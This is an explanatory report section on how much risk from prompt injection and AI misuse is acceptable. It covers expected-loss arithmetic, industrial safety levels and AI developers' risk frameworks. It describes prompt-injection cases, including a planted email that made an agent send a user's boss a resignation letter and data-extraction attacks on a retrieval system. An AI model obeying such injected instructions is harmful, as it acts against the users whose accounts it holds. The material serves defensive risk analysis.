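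A numerical threshold doesn't settle every dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, as Mowshowitz reports. The early-warning threshold of 2 falls within that range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. METR had been more critical of the February edition; its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low".

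An outside review is only as strong as the reviewers' access and independence. For the November review of the research section, METR saw extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, with access to internal messages and code. The Next Web reports that the model's review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the section without addressing them in more detail.

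## Setting an acceptable level of risk

The safety case in the previous section compared expected harm with a limit, *T*, but did not include a way to choose one. Limiting the attack success rate (ASR) would be simpler, but a rate per attempt does not account for how many attempts each user makes, how many people try, or how much harm each success does. xAI, which develops the Grok models, adopted such a limit in August 2025, when its risk framework called for models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. At 5% per attempt, a user who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting an answer.

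### From a success rate to yearly harm

If a system faces *N* attacks a year, each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and a success causes an average loss of *L*, the expected loss per year is

*N* × *p* × *L*

The mail agent from earlier examples has 10,000 customers and receives 50 attacks a day, each with a 1% chance of success. That makes 18,250 attacks and about 183 successes a year. If a successful attack costs the victim $2,000 on average (another assumed figure), the yearly loss is $365,000. An agent that only sorts newsletters might face as many attacks and fail just as often. If each successful attack wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the yearly loss is about $183.

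The loss can also grow while the ASR stays the same. If the mail company reached a million customers and attackers kept targeting each one at the same rate, the yearly loss would be $36.5 million.

Very different patterns of loss can have the same average. A single email that worked on all 10,000 mailboxes would cost $20 million, and one such disaster every 55 years would cost as much on average as 183 separate thefts a year. The company could pay for the thefts out of its revenue, but the disaster might bankrupt it. It therefore needs one limit on the average loss and another on the chance of a very large loss.

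### Working backward from a tolerable chance

Suppose that even one break would be unacceptable, and a company wants the yearly chance of a break to stay below 1% against a million attempts. If the attempts are independent, it needs

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≤ 0.01

which gives a *p* of about 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one in 100 million. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. At one test per second, they would take nine and a half years.

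In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret. According to Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, all 6,000 attempts failed and cost $500 to process. This shows only that the success rate was probably below 0.05%. At that rate, a million attempts would produce 500 breaks on average. At the same price per attempt, 300 million tests would cost $25 million, and they would provide little evidence about attacks that nobody had tried.

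Limiting the number of attempts makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the company could hold attackers to 1,000 attempts a year, a *p* of 10<sup>−5</sup> would be enough, and about 300,000 tests could support it.

### Lowering the rate, the attempts or the loss

Halving *N*, *p* or *L* reduces the expected loss equally, but each has different drawbacks and holds up differently when attackers improve. The table compares three changes to the mail agent, again with assumed figures. The last column shows what happens if someone finds an attack that works half the time. This is realistic, since OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made a particular request.

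| Change | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Yearly loss | Yearly loss if half of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,250 | 1% | $2,000 | $365,000 | $18.3 million |
| A second filter | 18,250 | 0.5% | $2,000 | $182,500 | $18.3 million |
| Reading mail only from known senders | 913 | 10% | $2,000 | $182,500 | $913,000 |
| Limits on what the agent can open and send | 18,250 | 1% | $200 | $36,500 | $1.8 million |

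The second filter halves the attack success rate but may add 5,000 false alarms a day. If each one takes ten cents' worth of a user's time, they cost $182,500 a year, exactly what the filter saves. The filter also gives no protection against a new attack that gets past both filters.

Limiting the agent to mail from known senders removes 95% of attacks in this example but only halves the loss, because the agent is more likely to obey messages from hijacked accounts. The limit also makes the agent ignore mail from new clients.

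The company could reduce the loss per success by keeping the agent away from password-reset messages and delaying any mail to a new address. Users would have to wait for some messages, but the expected loss would be 90% lower than it would otherwise be, however good the attacks become. Combining these limits with the rule on senders would reduce the yearly loss to about $18,000, or $91,000 against the stronger attack.

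### Thresholds in safety engineering

Safety engineers also start from a tolerable amount of harm and work backward. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, does this for equipment such as emergency shutoffs. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutoff may then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

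| Level | Chance of failure each time, if the system rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

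The shutoff needs SIL 3. The mail agent's defenses fail 1% of the time, which might be good enough for SIL 1 if they rarely had to act, but they have to act 50 times a day, so the limits on failures per hour apply. They let through about one attack every two days, or 0.02 an hour, which is 2,000 times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows.

Regulators set aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours by dividing up a total. They began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, which left 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for each. A limit therefore means little unless it specifies which risks it covers. For rocket launches, for example, US regulators once set a separate limit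 of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

British law also takes cost into account. It requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, extended this approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

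HSE's since-withdrawn guidance on major chemical hazards, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, shows how the cost test works. HSE values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so a measure that lowers the yearly chance of one death by one in 1,000 is worth £1,650 a year. HSE multiplies this by a proportion factor of at least 1, which rises as the risk approaches the unacceptable level. With a factor of 10, the highest that HSE mentions, the operator would have to adopt the measure unless it cost more than £16,500 a year. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show. This rule is useful for AI developers because their estimates are much less reliable than those of chemical engineers.

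### What an adversary changes

The shutoff calculation assumes that the number of emergencies doesn't depend on the quality of the shutoff. That is true of a pressure tank, where a weak valve doesn't make the pressure rise more often, but weak defenses attract attackers. If a jailbreak makes attacks ten times as likely to succeed and also attracts ten times as many attackers, the expected loss rises a hundredfold.

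Attackers also affect the size of the loss. An average loss is a fair guide for mechanical faults, which are as likely to occur on a quiet day as on a busy one, but someone attacking the mail agent can choose the mailbox of a company's finance director and wait until a large payment is due. The failure rate may also change, as the previous section explained.

IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing industrial control systems, defines security levels by the attacker a system should withstand. The lowest level covers casual or accidental misuse, and the highest covers skilled attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. A developer can use such a scale to state which attackers its safeguards should stop, but the developer still needs an estimate of harm to decide whether stopping them is enough.

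### Putting a price on safeguards

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) compared safeguards by how much money each would save. They built a question-answering system that could look up documents, using a small DeepSeek model and 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. They then used a program called Garak to attack it in five ways, including attempts to extract personal data and inject instructions.

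To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they used Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

All 50 attempts to extract personal data from the unprotected system succeeded, so Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated success rate of 51/52, or 98%. If none had succeeded, the estimate would have been 1/52, or 1.9%, instead of zero.

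Each kind of attack also had a triangular loss distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For leaked personal data these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on published figures for the cost of data breaches. A computer then ran 10,000 simulations, each time picking at random whether the attack succeeded and, if it did, drawing a loss from the distribution. The results show the average loss and how likely the loss is to exceed any given amount.

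Moulton and colleagues tested three safeguards and assumed each cost $30,000 a year. The return on control is the reduction in expected loss divided by that cost.

| Safeguard | Expected loss | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | |
| Access control, which keeps the personal records out of reach | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction of names and numbers in retrieved documents | $134,425 | $5.97 |
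| NeMo Guardrails, a filter on the model's answers | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The safeguards that kept personal data away from the model did far better than the filter that checked its answers. This fits the earlier argument for containment, but the test covered only one configuration of the filter. Even the filter's five-cent return was an artifact of the simulation, because the filter did not reduce the number of successful attacks of any kind.

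The dollar figures are much less reliable than the ranking. They are based on the losses from one attack of each kind but a full year's cost for each safeguard. If that set of attacks came only once in ten years, access control would return about 98 cents per dollar spent. To use the figures, a company would have to supply its own estimate of how often attacks occur and replace Garak's standard attacks with adaptive ones.

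Laplace's rule also has a large effect when no attack succeeds. With access control in place, all 50 attempts to extract personal data failed, so the remaining expected loss of about $3,200 for that category comes entirely from the rule. Another 450 failed attempts would have cut that loss to roughly $370. Fifty failures are also compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, three times the rule's estimate, although Moulton and colleagues call the rule conservative.

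The model's most serious weakness is its treatment of rare, very large losses. The triangle for personal data stops at $500,000, so any larger loss has a probability of zero in the model. If one leak in 1,000 led to lawsuits costing $500 million, those cases alone would add about $500,000 to the average cost of a leak, more than the study's expected loss from all five attacks combined. Raising the maximum would not fully solve the problem, because 10,000 simulations have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. An analyst has to examine such events separately and decide whether the company could survive them.

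### When one success may be enough

Average loss is a good guide to acceptable risk when losses are small and numerous and somebody can pay for them. If a jailbroken model helped someone kill thousands of people, nobody could undo the harm and no developer could compensate for it. For harms like this, the limit on acceptable risk has to apply to the chance that the event happens at all.

Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt to build a weapon with a model's help, and that only one in 1,000 would succeed even with its full cooperation, because the remaining steps are hard. Keeping the yearly chance of a disaster below one in 10,000 would require safeguards that fail against at most one attacker in 1,000. This limit is per attacker, and each may send thousands of prompts. If a more capable model raised the chance of success to one in ten, the safeguards could fail against at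 most one attacker in 100,000.

Testing could hardly establish even the easier figure. By the rule of three, testers would need to run 3,000 separate attack campaigns without a success. At two weeks each, these would take one person about 115 years. The uplift model in the previous section avoids the need for so many tests by estimating how long safeguards delay attackers, but it depends heavily on expert opinion.

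A limit of one in 10,000 would also be lax by the standards of other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 is unacceptable and one in a million is acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter at both levels.

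### Limits in AI frameworks and law

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI developers' safety frameworks most often use capability thresholds, which are limits based on what a model can do. A typical one might require stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the yearly chance of a given attack by more than a stated number of percentage points.

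Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself and let a company treat different dangers consistently. Setting the limit in advance also keeps a company from deciding, after it sees an estimate, that the result is acceptable. But risk estimates are still unreliable, and a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step toward an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

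The details of a risk threshold can change its meaning. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to develop. A limit on relative increases would treat a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks like a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, so Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why these tiers keep risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed. They can base this decision on estimates as loose as "moderate"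 or "critical".

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own risk tolerance but must set it in advance. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains several numbers but no acceptable probability of harm. One threshold covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and another applies if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. For simpler chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but the policy does not define "significantly". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not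 guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", although the August report gave the overall risk from misalignment only as "low".

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more specific about severity. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like Anthropic's policy, it does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable.

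### Is 99% a failing grade?

Some security experts reject the idea of a tolerable failure rate for prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find the attacks that get through. In an earlier post, Willison cites parameterized queries, which fully prevent SQL injection, to answer the common objection that no security fix is perfect. A programmer who applies them wrongly can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. If parameterized queries worked only 99% of the time, no system that relied on them would be safe.

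In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says neither is likely to ever be fully solved. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, partly by training an automated attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do. In one test, that attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

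Experience with fraud and spam supports OpenAI's view for some kinds of loss. The Nilson Report, a payments newsletter, put worldwide losses from card fraud at about $34 billion in 2023, or less than seven cents for every $100 spent. Banks accept these losses because they can cap and often reverse payments, they learn of most fraud fairly quickly, and they spread the cost across all their customers. Spam filters also miss some messages, but users can delete each one in a second.

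An AI agent that issues refunds can meet the same conditions. In an example from OpenAI, customers will sometimes deceive a support agent, whether human or AI, but ordinary software limits how much the agent can give each customer. If the limit is $50 per customer and 1,000 customers cheat successfully in a year, the company loses at most $50,000 that year. Since the loss is already limited, a filter that stops 99% of attempts is very useful for reducing it further.

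Willison's standard fits losses that nobody can cap or reverse. A company can't recall a leaked medical file, and a stolen password may open other accounts before anyone notices. If an attacker can try repeatedly, a filter that stops 99% of attacks only delays such a loss. The designer should remove the agent's access to the file or password instead of improving the filter from 99% to 99.9%. For catastrophic misuse, where the model's answer may itself be the harm, the developer should likewise withhold the capability or offer it only to people it has vetted.

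Willison praises Atlas's logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends using it whenever a task allows. They disagree mainly about whether an agent should act inside a user's accounts while its defenses can still fail.

### Who bears the risk and who may accept it

The mail agent's yearly loss of $365,000 averages $36.50 per customer, but it falls entirely on about 183 customers, who lose $2,000 each. Many people might accept a loss of $36.50 a year for a useful product, and the company could spread the loss this way by reimbursing victims and raising its price by about $3 a month. It would then also have a financial reason to reduce the loss, because it would be paying the reimbursements.

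Customers can reasonably accept a risk if they understand it and can refuse it. OpenAI advises Atlas users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, review the actions it asks them to confirm, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with all their email. Willison objects that leaving security decisions to users places an unfair burden on almost all of them. Even a careful user can't consent for other people, such as friends and clients whose private messages are in the user's mailbox.

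People outside a developer don't get to choose how much risk of catastrophic misuse they accept. They also can't rely on the developer to reimburse them, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set limits on such risks, although regulators would need considerable expertise to check companies' estimates. Until regulators set limits, developers do so implicitly each time they release a model.

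At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy normally make the final decision. Anthropic acknowledges the problem with this arrangement in the policy and suggests that third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep to a strict limit on risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for its own conduct and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace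 of development.

Anthropic may now justify a release partly by its marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must also approve the risk report. Koessler and colleagues see a danger in this reasoning when companies count models they expect rivals to release. Each company could then take more risk because it expects the others to, and the total could exceed what any of them would have accepted alone.
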